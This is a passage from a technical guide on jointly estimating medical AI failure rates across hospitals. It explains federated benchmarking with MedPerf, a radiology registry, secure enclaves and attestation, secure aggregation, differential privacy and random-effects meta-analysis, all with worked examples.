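The simplest arrangement suits a system already in use, because each participant's logs contain its past outputs. The coordinator writes a script that selects a random sample of cases, presents them to local reviewers and totals their verdicts. A hospital's privacy officer can read the resulting file in under a minute before anyone sends it.

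The script's main weakness is that nobody outside the hospital can see when it goes wrong. Suppose it selects only drug orders with the status "signed", and one hospital gives a different status to orders that a pharmacist has corrected. The script would skip the orders most likely to contain an AI error, and the hospital would report an error rate that is too low. The coordinator can catch some of these mistakes by sending invented records with known failures for the script to find. The script should also report how many orders it excluded and why, since a hospital that excludes 30% of its orders when the others exclude 2% probably has a problem.

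New questions are slow to answer because, as Scheibner and colleagues observe, sites have to agree in advance on what to measure, often with manual approval at each site. DataSHIELD, a system for medical research, lets approved analysts send further commands to the sites and receive summaries. This is more flexible, but each additional summary can reveal a little more about the people in the records.

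### Sending the model to the data

A script can only count failures that have already happened. Testing how a new model would perform on the hospitals' patients requires running it on their records, and MedPerf lets each hospital do that itself. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes MedPerf as an open platform built by a consortium that included more than 20 companies, 20 academic institutions and nine hospitals.

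In MedPerf, a committee first defines the task, the labeling method and the measures of performance. Each hospital then downloads three software containers, which are packages with everything a program needs to run. The first converts the hospital's data to a common format and checks it, the second contains the model, and the third compares the model's answers with the hospital's labels. The computers don't need a network connection while the model runs, which makes it easier to establish exactly what information left the hospital. MedPerf's server keeps a register of datasets, models and results but stores no patient data.

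Results go to the server only after the hospital approves them. This protects the hospital, but it also lets staff withhold embarrassing results. Because hospitals register their datasets beforehand, the coordinator can at least see which results are missing, and should publish the number of missing results with the joint estimate.

The model's owner takes a risk too, since every hospital gets a copy that someone could try to reverse-engineer. Karargyris and colleagues rely partly on standard contract terms that forbid this. They hope these terms will also save time, because hospitals often take several months to negotiate a data-sharing agreement.

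Sending a standard container to every site removes the local settings. This makes the comparison between sites fair, but the results don't measure how often the system fails in daily use at a hospital that has changed those settings.

### What happened when 32 institutions tried it

The largest published test of this arrangement is the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, whose organizers used MedPerf to send models to hospitals on six continents. The models outlined brain tumors on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions, 24 of which had contributed no training data. The developers had trained the models on pooled scans, so only the testing was federated.

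The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the region $\hat Y$ that the model marks with the region $Y$ that experts marked:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|Y \cap \hat Y|}{|Y| + |\hat Y|}$$

The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If two regions contain 100 points each and share 90, the score is 0.9. Two human experts who outline the same tumor score about 0.83 on average.

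The best model did very well on typical cases, with median scores above 0.9 at most institutions, but nearly every model scored noticeably lower at several others. Scores for the same model differed much more between institutions than scores for the best models differed within one, so a hospital would learn more from a test on its own patients than from the overall ranking.

Zenk and colleagues call the drops in average score moderate. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports a larger gap for one model in the FeTS project, which had 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another, but does not name the model or specify the measure. The worst failures were in individual cases, and also occurred at institutions that had supplied training data. In the cases the organizers could inspect, the top model sometimes mistook signs of another disease for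 swelling around the tumor, or missed a small second growth. Averages hide failures like these, so a safety evaluation would have to count them separately.

#### Technical faults

The organizers tried the system at a few sites first and tested a reference model everywhere, but setup still took several weeks. Some hospitals' IT departments didn't allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organizers converted the models to another format. At other sites, some of the older models wouldn't run on the graphics processors. The organizers couldn't log in to fix anything, so they worked from log files, emails and video calls.

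Five institutions could run only some of the models, and the organizers left four institutions out of the ranking. Computing time was a minor problem by comparison, since one processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient.

#### Labeling faults

After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share their labels for 1,201 patients. One organizer reviewed them and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or very noisy, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the annotators had marked blood as tumor. Excluding the 125 cases barely changed the results, perhaps because the models had learned from training data with some of the same mistakes. More than half of the test cases never left their hospitals, so nobody outside could check them.

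The organizers also found a partial remedy that hospitals could apply without showing anyone their records. They sorted the cases by how well the labels agreed with a strong existing model, and the fifth with the lowest agreement contained 54% of the major errors. Checking only those cases would save a lot of work but miss almost half of the major errors.

Checks of this kind can miss a model's mistakes when the labels contain the same mistakes. At many of the hospitals, existing models drew the initial outlines and neuroradiologists corrected them to produce the labels. If a neuroradiologist overlooked a mistake in an outline and the tested model repeated it, the test counted it as a correct answer.

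A 10% error rate in the labels is tolerable for comparing average scores, but it would ruin an estimate of rare failures. At 6 failures per 10,000 cases, there would be more than 160 faulty labels for every real failure, so experts would have to re-examine each apparent failure before counting it. Because of privacy constraints, Zenk and colleagues also had little information about the patients or scanners behind the test cases, which limited what they could learn about why models failed at particular sites.

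Despite these difficulties, 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study of patients after treatment by August 2024, according to MLCommons, the industry group that runs MedPerf.

### Sending records to a registry

The American College of Radiology (ACR) takes a more traditional approach with Assess-AI, a registry for monitoring AI systems in radiology departments. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, participating sites send the AI system's results, the text of the radiologist's report, patient demographics and technical details of the scan. Software at the hospital replaces patient numbers with codes that only the hospital can trace back to patients. Each site is responsible for removing other identifying details, including any in the free text, and can preview the data before sending it.

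The registry requires the date of the scan. An exact date is one of HIPAA's 18 identifiers, so these records don't meet the standard that requires removing all of them. Sites sign a business associate agreement when they join. They also pay a one-time registration fee of $500, plus between $1,500 and $12,500 for Assess-AI, depending on how many locations and radiologists they have.

In return, the registry shows each site how often its AI system's results agree with its radiologists' reports, alongside national figures and those of similar hospitals. A commercial language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain, and the registry compares that answer with the AI system's result. When the two disagree, staff can examine the case locally. The registry covers twelve uses of AI, including the detection of blood clots in the lungs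 and fractures in the neck.

ACR calls the language model's answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. Like other automated graders, the language model can make more mistakes than the AI system makes real errors, and it may misread some hospitals' reports more often than others.

Agreement can be misleading as well. If the AI system and the radiologist miss the same bleed, the registry records a success. Such shared misses are more likely if the radiologist saw the AI result first and relied on it. A disagreement rate is therefore a good way to notice that something has changed at a site, but a poor estimate of how often patients are at risk.

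Still, if participants realize after a year that their definition of failure was wrong, a registry can apply a new one to all the old records within days, which is very hard to do with scripts or traveling models. But the registry has a copy of everyone's records and every site's results, so participants have to trust it with both.

### Meeting in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs an agreed program on data the computer's owner can't read. It is meant to let institutions analyze their data together without a trusted party. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

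The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's digital signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the evaluation program, the chip also computes a hash of that layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.

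Before a hospital sends any records, it asks for a signed report of these fingerprints, a step called attestation. The request includes a fresh random number that the report must contain, so nobody can substitute an old report. The hospital compares the fingerprints with those of the program it approved, which it can compute itself if the source code is public. If they match, it sends its records through an encrypted channel that ends inside that enclave. The program runs, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

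MedPerf began to offer this option in August 2026, using Google's cloud. Mitchell reports that neither Google nor the other participants can see the patient data or the model's code. This solves the model owner's problem, because hospitals no longer receive a copy of the model. But the patient records now leave the hospital, though encrypted. Under US government guidance on HIPAA, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient data counts as a business associate even if it has no key, so the hospital still needs an agreement with it. In an earlier MedPerf prototype, the enclave could run on the hospital's premises, which would avoid the transfer.

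### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluators' secrets were test questions rather than patient records. Evaluators want to hide their questions from AI companies, because a model that has seen them in training will score too well, and the companies want to hide their models' parameters.

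AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and the Singapore institute used its own prompts on harmful content in a local context. Both sides submitted code and approved each other's through PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, an old model and five test questions.

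Trask and colleagues give no scores from either test, so the pilot mainly shows that two organizations with real secrets were willing to use the procedure. They put the extra computation at less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort, and six hospitals would need more of both than two organizations did.

The pilot also fell short of its own design in ways that affected whom the evaluators had to trust. Ideally, each side can inspect the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out. Some of Google's code met neither condition, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. For a group of hospitals, an independent verifier would be better,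 and Google Cloud describes third-party attestation as an option for regulated industries.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on private methods for evaluating AI.

### What attestation proves

Attestation proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip, as long as the chip's secrets are safe. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies it to AI safety benchmarks, so that an outsider can check a published result without trusting whoever ran the test. Attestation would let the six institutions rule out the possibility that a coordinator had quietly changed the formula or left out E.

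The condition about the chip may not hold. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server extracts the keys that sign attestation reports. It worked on recent Intel and AMD chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, but a cloud operator has physical access and could attempt this attack alone. Participants therefore still rely on the operator to be honest and to keep intruders away from its servers.

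The program can also have flaws, and attestation would still certify it. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a review of enclaves that process private WhatsApp messages. The auditors found 28 problems, including eight that could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Their first lesson is never to trust data that the fingerprint doesn't cover.

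Patient records are that kind of data. If F deletes three failures before it uploads its 5,000 cases, or if its reviewers never noticed them, the enclave will still run the approved program correctly and report zero failures with a valid signature. The enclave could record a fingerprint of F's file so that any later change would be detected, but the fingerprint can't show that the file was complete when F uploaded it.

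The six institutions would gain little from an enclave if they only want to count past failures. Running the same script at every site would produce the count at a fraction of the cost, and secure aggregation could hide each institution's figures from the coordinator. An enclave makes more sense if they want one grader to check everyone's records, or if the supplier won't release its model. Small hospitals with nobody to review cases may be better off with a registry, provided someone at the registry checks a sample of the labels by hand.

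## Adding up results without revealing them

If each institution runs the script and sends its counts, the coordinator still sees all six rows of the table, including E's 60 failures per 10,000. But the coordinator needs only two totals for the joint estimate, 12 failures and 20,000 cases. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator compute totals like these without learning any institution's counts.

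### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known version, which a team at Google developed to add up model updates from phones. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds everything up.

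For example, institutions A, B and C found 2, 1 and 0 failures. They do all arithmetic modulo 100, so numbers wrap around after 99. This means 103 becomes 3, and −7 becomes 93. A and B share the mask 17, A and C share 5, and B and C share 9. In each pair, the institution that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Institution | Failures | Calculation | Number sent |
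|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 17 + 5 = 24 | 24 |
| B | 1 | 1 − 17 + 9 = −7 | 93 |
| C | 0 | 0 − 5 − 9 = −14 | 86 |

The coordinator adds 24, 93 and 86 to get 203, which is 3 modulo 100, the true number of failures.

The coordinator can't work out the individual counts from the three messages. If A and B had found no failures and C had found 3, the masks 17, 7 and 10 would have produced the same messages. Every combination of counts that adds up to 3 fits the messages under some set of masks, and all these sets are equally likely. The wrapping matters because in ordinary arithmetic an unusually large or small message would reveal something about the count. The modulus also has to be larger than any possible total, so for case counts the participants might use a million.

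With $x_i$ for participant $i$'s figure, $m_{ij}$ for the mask that $i$ and $j$ share and $M$ for the modulus, each participant sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ij} \pmod{M}$$

In practice, software generates the masks. Each participant publishes one key and keeps another private. Any two participants can each combine their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret number, which nobody else can compute. A random-number generator then expands that secret into as many masks as they need, so a long table is as easy to protect as a single count.

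The coordinator usually passes the public keys along, and Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that it could substitute its own keys and read the messages. Phones have little defense against this, but six hospitals can detect a substitution by reading their keys' fingerprints to each other on a call.

### When a participant drops out

Suppose C's connection fails after everyone has agreed on masks but before C sends its 86. The coordinator adds the 24 and 93 from A and B and gets 117, which is 17 modulo 100, although A and B found only 3 failures between them. The extra 14 comes from the masks that A and B share with C.

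To prepare for dropouts, each participant uses Shamir secret sharing to split its secret key into shares and gives one to each of the others. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on that line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, but two determine the line and therefore the secret. Curves of higher degree need more points, so participants can choose how many shares are needed to recover a key. When C drops out, enough of the others send in their shares of C's key for the coordinator to reconstruct C's masks and subtract the 14.

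This repair creates a new weakness. If C's message was only late, the coordinator now has both the 86 and C's masks. It can add back the 14 to get 100, which is 0 modulo 100, and so learn that C's count is 0. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore add a private mask, which each participant draws alone and also splits into shares. If C's private mask is 40, C sends 26 instead of 86. The coordinator may ask for shares of C's pairwise masks if C dropped out, or shares of its private mask if C's message arrived. Honest participants never supply both. If the 26 arrives late, the coordinator can remove the pairwise masks to get 40, but it can't tell how much of that is the private mask.

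If the coordinator follows the protocol, more than half the participants have to supply shares, which means at least four of the six. A dishonest coordinator might tell some participants that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't, to collect both kinds of share. Bonawitz and colleagues raise the threshold to two thirds to prevent this, and to four fifths if the coordinator can also read some participants' computer memory. Four fifths of six rounds up to five, so the calculation would then fail whenever two institutions were missing.

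Participants can avoid most of this complexity by splitting their counts between two servers. A could split its 2 into 58 and 44, which add up to 102, or 2 modulo 100. B could split its 1 into 30 and 71, and C its 0 into 85 and 15. Modulo 100, one server adds 58, 30 and 85 to get 73, the other adds 44, 71 and 15 to get 30, and the two results add up to 3, the total count. Each institution can go offline as soon as it has sent its pieces. However, the two servers could reconstruct every count by comparing what they received, so they need operators who won't collude, perhaps a university and a hospital association.

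### What the total still reveals

None of these protocols hides the total, and every participant knows its own part of it. With two participants, secure aggregation hides nothing from them, because A can subtract its 2 from the total of 3 and learn that B found 1. With three participants and the same total, A learns only that B and C found 1 between them, but A and C can work out B's count if they share their own. Colluding participants can learn the sum of everyone else's figures, so five of the six institutions could work out the sixth's. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) makes the same point about anyone who knows every input but one. A consortium should therefore set a minimum number of contributors and count three hospitals with the same owner as one.

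By subtracting its own figures from the totals, E can also see that its failure rate is 19 times that of the other five, which is probably the most important thing it could learn from the project. The coordinator can't see this, and it wouldn't notice if E typed 600 instead of 6 unless participants attached a cryptographic proof that each hidden number is within a plausible range.

### What secure aggregation costs

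Secure aggregation takes little computing. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) simulated groups of 10, 40 and 70 institutions on one computer. The institutions trained a model on recordings of brain activity, and each update contained 60,034 numbers. With 10 institutions, 100 rounds of aggregation took a total of about 9 seconds and 248 megabytes of messages. A pool that counts failures would send only a few dozen numbers once or twice a year.

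Larger groups need a more efficient design, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants. With 70 institutions, 100 rounds took 814 seconds under the original protocol and 49 seconds when each institution shared masks with only 11 neighbors. *DisAgg* (2026) puts the total work for such sparse designs at roughly $N \log N$ for $N$ participants, compared with $N^2$ when everyone pairs with everyone.

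In the simulation, complete training rounds took about 56% longer with secure aggregation than without it, and the protocol steps that Rajabi and Toorani timed explain very little of the difference. The simulation didn't include any institution dropping out, so the figures don't show how long recovery from a dropout takes.

Rajabi and Toorani also tested protections against a dishonest coordinator. Signed messages about who took part tripled the aggregation time for 10 institutions, to 26 seconds. In another variant, each institution sends a notary five weighted sums of its numbers, using weights known to everyone. The notary adds up these sums, and the institutions use the resulting totals to check the coordinator's total.

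The notary would be a bad choice for pooling failure counts. Five weighted sums reveal little about 60,034 numbers, but if an institution sent only two numbers, its failures and its cases, the notary could use the five sums to work out both. The check also fails to detect a coordinator that leaves E out of both the total and the list it gives the notary. Publishing the list of contributors would let E see the omission and object.

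For a hospital, the number of messages may matter more than the computing time, since a privacy officer might want to approve each message. According to *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), earlier protocols take eight rounds of communication. In the protocol it proposes, each participant sends one message, and a committee drawn from the other participants helps remove the masks. The server needed 0.31 seconds of computing time for 1,000 participants. But committee members contribute no figures of their own in that round, and the protocol can tolerate only fewer than a third of them dropping out or misbehaving. Thousands of phones can meet those conditions more easily than six hospitals.

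### Differential privacy

An exact total can also reveal information about a patient. Someone who knows of 11 failures and suspects that a neighbor's case was another can confirm the suspicion from a published total of 12. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the total, so that the published figure would have been almost as likely without the neighbor's failure.

The formal definition compares two sets of records, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. A method $M$ satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

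$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (Rahimian, Panny and Joshi, 2026) illustrates this with a heart patient considering a clinical trial. The patient's condition adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a stroke, and an insurer who learned of it would raise the premium by $600. If the insurer starts from the general population's risk of 0.01% and the trial publishes its results at ε = 1, the insurer's estimate can rise to at most 0.027%, which would add about $5 to the premium.

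The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. It adds noise $z$ with the probability density

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where Δ is the most that one record can change the result. One case can change the number of failures by 1, so Δ = 1 if the number of cases reviewed is public. If the true count is 11 instead of 12, the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}$, which is $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires.

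The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$, or about 1.4 failures at ε = 1. A reader might see 10.9 or 13.2 instead of 12. The coordinator can publish $b$ without weakening the protection, which comes from the random draw. Readers need $b$ to widen the confidence interval correctly.

### Where to add the noise

How much this protection reduces accuracy depends heavily on where the noise is added. The table compares three options for the six institutions at ε = 1. Chance alone gives the count of 12 a standard deviation of about 3.5, or 1.7 per 10,000 cases.

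| Where the noise goes | Standard deviation in failures | Per 10,000 cases | Whom a patient has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on the total | 1.4 | 0.7 | The hospital and whoever adds the noise |
| Once at each of the six sites | 3.5 | 1.7 | The hospital |
| On every record | 136 | 68 | Nobody |

#### Noise on the total

A single noise term raises the overall standard deviation from 3.5 failures to $\sqrt{12 + 2}$, or 3.7. This widens the interval by about 8%, and reviewing about 15% more cases would offset the increase.

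Whoever adds the noise would normally see the exact total first. To avoid this, each institution can add a small piece of the noise before masking its count. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, give the formula for $n$ participants:

$$\text{Laplace}(b) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (G_k - G'_k), \qquad G_k,\, G'_k \sim \text{Gamma}(1/n,\ b)$$

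For six institutions, each piece of noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6. One piece is too small to protect anyone on its own, but the masks hide the individual counts, and the pieces add up to exactly one Laplace term. Masked arithmetic requires whole numbers, so real systems use a whole-number version of the formula.

Colluding participants can subtract their own pieces of the noise from the total and leave too little behind. To protect against $t$ colluders among $n$ participants, everyone has to add more noise, which multiplies the total variance by $n/(n-t)$. Protecting against two colluders among the six participants raises the standard deviation from 1.4 to 1.7, and protecting against five raises it to 3.5, the same as if every site had added a full noise term.

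Several servers can instead generate the noise jointly in encrypted form, so that nobody knows any part of it. Capano and colleagues took 6 seconds to generate one Laplace value this way with three servers that followed the protocol, and 35 seconds with two servers when one of them might cheat. This is too slow for most model training, which needs fresh noise at every step, but fast enough for a total that the coordinator publishes once a year.

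Large companies already combine secure aggregation with noise. Capano and colleagues cite two examples, Google's next-word predictions for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple's system for learning which scenes people often photograph. *Federated Analytics* (Elkordy, Ezzeldin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google has also used federated methods to evaluate Gboard's models, measuring their accuracy against what people typed without collecting the text. Rahimian and colleagues describe large-scale use of differential privacy in healthcare as still limited, with a release from Israel's birth registry as a possible exception.

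#### Noise at each site

If every institution adds a full Laplace term, the six variances of 2 add up to 12. The noise is then as large as the sampling error, and the interval becomes about 41% wider. In return, patients' privacy no longer depends on the coordinator or the other hospitals. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) emphasizes that this protection holds even if an attacker has access to the server, the other institutions and the messages between them. Each hospital can also choose its own ε, which helps when some face stricter laws.

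The coordinator could do without secure aggregation, but then it would see six separate counts, each with a little noise added. E's 6 might arrive as 5 or 7, which would still stand out for 1,000 cases, so the noise would protect E's patients without hiding that E's result is unusual.

Patients who visit several hospitals get weaker protection. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (Liu and Li, 2026) explains that if each of $k$ institutions protects its own figures at $\varepsilon$, the overall guarantee for someone with records at all of them weakens to $k\varepsilon$. For a patient with records at three hospitals, the factor of 2.7 becomes 20.

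That is a worst case, and Liu and Li also ask how many institutions an attacker would need to identify someone. They assume each institution gives a separate noisy yes-or-no answer about the same person. For a population of 20,000 at ε = 1, their formulas imply identification is unreliable with fewer than about 90 institutions and almost certain well above 180. The risk is much lower for six hospitals that publish only totals.

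#### Noise on every record

Randomized response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, adds noise to each record. At ε = 1, the software reports each case's true result with probability 73% and the opposite with probability 27%. The six institutions would report about 5,384 failures, nearly all of them false. The coordinator can correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using 73% as the sensitivity and 27% as the false-alarm rate, but the corrected rate has a standard error of 68 per 10,000, which is too large to detect a true rate of 6 per 10,000.

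According to Cormode and Markov, the error of an average over $M$ records generally shrinks in proportion to $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{M})$ when noise is added to every record, and to $1/(\varepsilon M)$ when participants share one noise term. For 20,000 records at ε = 1, these terms are about 71 and 0.5 per 10,000. With noise on every record, reducing the error to 1.7 per 10,000 would take about 31 million records. Google has run into this limit. Capano and colleagues mention that its system for collecting usage data failed to detect a signal that a million users shared, despite billions of reports.

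Randomizing each record makes sense on phones because their owners may not want to trust anyone with their data. A hospital already has its patients' records, so hiding them from its own software has no benefit.

### Hiding an institution

These calculations all protect a single record. E also wants to hide its failure rate, which requires the published total to look almost the same whatever E's count was. If the protocol assumes that an institution can contribute up to 10 failures, Δ is 10 instead of 1. At ε = 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 14 failures, more than the total of 12.

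The noise that protects single records gives almost no protection to a whole institution. If an institution reports ten failures, each protected at ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 10, which allows their inclusion to make a result about 22,000 times as likely. In *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of extension too weak to be useful and list guarantees for whole institutions among the open research problems.

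A lower cap reduces the noise but undercounts failures at the institutions where the system does worst. With a cap of 3, the standard deviation falls to about 4, but E has to report 3 failures instead of 6, and the total drops to 9.

Adding institutions helps, but reviewing more cases at the same six doesn't solve the problem. If each of the six reviewed ten times as many cases, the failures would rise tenfold, but so would the cap and the noise. Sixty institutions with the same average number of failures would find about 120 in total, and noise of 14 would be only slightly larger than the sampling error of 11. With 600 institutions, the noise would hardly matter.

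A small consortium can therefore protect its patients' records with little loss of accuracy, but it can hardly hide a whole institution by adding noise. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about model training, where hiding a whole participant reduces accuracy more when there are few participants. They argue that hospitals, banks and schools should protect the people in their records, since privacy laws mostly concern people and may require institutions to disclose that they take part.

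Participation is hard to keep secret in any case. Kotevska and colleagues cite a training project on a supercomputer in which communication time per round rose from about 33 to 275 seconds as the number of participants grew to 96. Anyone who could time the rounds could therefore learn something about who was taking part. For E, the practical protections are secure aggregation, enough honest co-participants and whatever legal privilege covers its findings.

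### Small counts and overlapping totals

Withholding small counts is simpler than adding noise, but under Medicare's rule against publishing counts from 1 to 10, the six institutions could publish almost no breakdown of their 12 failures. If 11 failures involved adults and 1 involved a child, they would have to withhold the 1. They would also have to withhold the 11, because anyone could subtract it from 12 to get the 1.

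Larger pools have the same problem. Suppose a pool finds 60 failures: 4 among children, 23 among adults under 65 and 33 among older people. If the coordinator withholds only the 4, readers can recover it by subtraction, since 60 − 23 − 33 = 4. If the coordinator withholds the 23 as well, readers learn only that the two hidden counts add up to 27. This hides the exact numbers, but it gives no guarantee comparable to the one ε provides, and readers with inside knowledge may still work them out.

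The rule should apply only to what the coordinator publishes, not to what participants send. If the six institutions applied it to their own messages, the pool would contain only the results from C and F, which show no failures in 6,500 cases.

Several harmless-looking totals can also expose one institution in combination. Suppose the coordinator publishes three figures: 12 failures at all six institutions, 9 at the teaching hospitals (A, B and E) and 9 at those that use the system at night (C, D and E). Each total covers at least three institutions. Adding the two nines and subtracting the 12 gives

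$$(A + B + E) + (C + D + E) - (A + B + C + D + E + F) = E - F = 6$$

F's count can't be negative, so every reader now knows E found at least 6 failures. F knows its own count was zero, so it also knows E's exact count.

Before anyone starts counting, the participants can prevent this by listing all the totals they plan to publish. Each total is a linear equation, and a short program can test whether some combination of them isolates one institution's count. The program should repeat the test for each participant, treating that participant's own count as known, which would have caught F's calculation.

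Adding noise also helps, but overlapping totals need more of it. A failure at E appears in all three published figures, so to keep ε = 1 for the whole release, each figure needs noise with a standard deviation of about 4.2 instead of 1.4. The estimate of E − F would then typically be off by about 7, which hides E's count well, but the main total also becomes three times as noisy. Separate age groups don't need the extra noise because each failure falls into only one group.

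A restarted calculation can leak in the same way. Suppose D misses the deadline, the coordinator unmasks a total of 9 for the other five institutions, and everyone then repeats the calculation with D included. The new total is 12, so D found 3. New masks don't help, because the coordinator can still subtract one total from the other. OPA prevents a related trick by tying each message to one round, so that a coordinator can't ask the committee to unmask it again as part of a different group. With six institutions, the simplest approach is to wait until all six have sent their masked counts before anyone helps to unmask the total.

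## Combining results when institutions differ

Through secure aggregation, the coordinator learns of 12 failures in 20,000 cases, or 6 per 10,000. The institutions' rates range from 0 to 60 per 10,000, so the coordinator could use a joint figure to answer any of at least three different questions.

| Question | Answer in the example, per 10,000 | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system fail over all the participants' cases? | 6 | A regulator adding up the harm |
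| What is the rate at a typical institution? | Mean 12, median 4.5 | A hospital association |
| What rate might the next institution see? | Anything from almost 0 to about 56 | A hospital deciding whether to buy |

The first answer weights every case equally, so D counts six times as much as E. The mean of the six rates weights every institution equally and is twice as high, because E counts as much as D. The median is lower because it does not depend on how bad E's result is. The range in the last row comes from a model described below.

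The interval of 3.1 to 10.5 per 10,000 around the joint rate still answers the first question when institutions differ, because the total number of failures varies by chance about as much however they are spread across institutions. The interval applies only to these six institutions with their present caseloads. If E reviewed 2,000 cases next year and no institution's failure rate changed, the joint rate would rise from 6 to about 8.6 per 10,000.

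### Testing whether the differences are real

If every institution had the same true rate $p$, institution $k$ with $n_k$ cases would expect $n_k p$ failures. Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares these expected numbers with the observed numbers $x_k$. With $N$ for all cases, it simplifies to

$$X^2 = \sum_k \frac{(x_k - n_k p)^2}{n_k p} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_k \frac{x_k^2}{n_k} - Np$$

In the example, $X^2$ is 0.0389/0.0006 − 12, or 52.8. If the true rates were equal, it would average about 5, the number of institutions minus one (the degrees of freedom). E contributes 48.6 because it found 6 failures, when equal rates would give an expected 0.6. F, which found no failures, contributes only 3.

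A standard chi-squared table gives a probability of about 4 in 10 billion for a result this extreme. The table is reliable only when most expected counts are about five or more, and here all six are below four. A simulation avoids this problem. It distributes the 12 failures at random, in proportion to the caseloads, recalculates $X^2$, and repeats this millions of times. The true probability is about 6.5 in a million, more than 10,000 times the table's figure, but the conclusion is the same.

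Without E, $X^2$ falls to 3.2, and chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 52% of the time. The other five institutions could therefore share one rate, but they had only six failures among them, so the test would miss all but very large differences.

Both parts of the formula are sums, so secure aggregation can compute them. Each institution calculates its $x_k^2/n_k$, multiplies it by a million to get a whole number (1,000 for A and 36,000 for E), and masks the result. The coordinator unmasks only the total, 38,900.

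This hides the counts only if the caseloads are also secret. There are 6,188 ways to divide 12 failures among six institutions, and only the true one gives 38,900, so a coordinator who knew the caseloads could work out every count by trying every division. But the simulation needs the caseloads, so it is safer to run the whole test in a secure enclave and release only whether the probability is below an agreed limit.

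### Fixed-effect and random-effects models

A fixed-effect model (or common-effect model) assumes that all institutions have the same true rate and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that each institution has its own true rate, drawn from some distribution. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, write the usual version as

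$$y_k = \theta_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \theta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $y_k$ is the result that institution $k$ observes, $\theta_k$ is its true value, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the chance error. The standard deviation $\tau$ measures how much the true values differ, and $\tau = 0$ gives the fixed-effect model. To estimate the mean $\mu$, the coordinator weights each result by $1/(\sigma_k^2 + \tau^2)$. When $\tau$ is small, large institutions get most of the weight. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become nearly equal, and the estimate moves from the rate over all cases toward the unweighted mean across institutions.

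Mátrai and colleagues think the fixed-effect model is rarely plausible in medicine. Even when the estimate of $\tau$ is zero, they think it safer to assume some differences remain.

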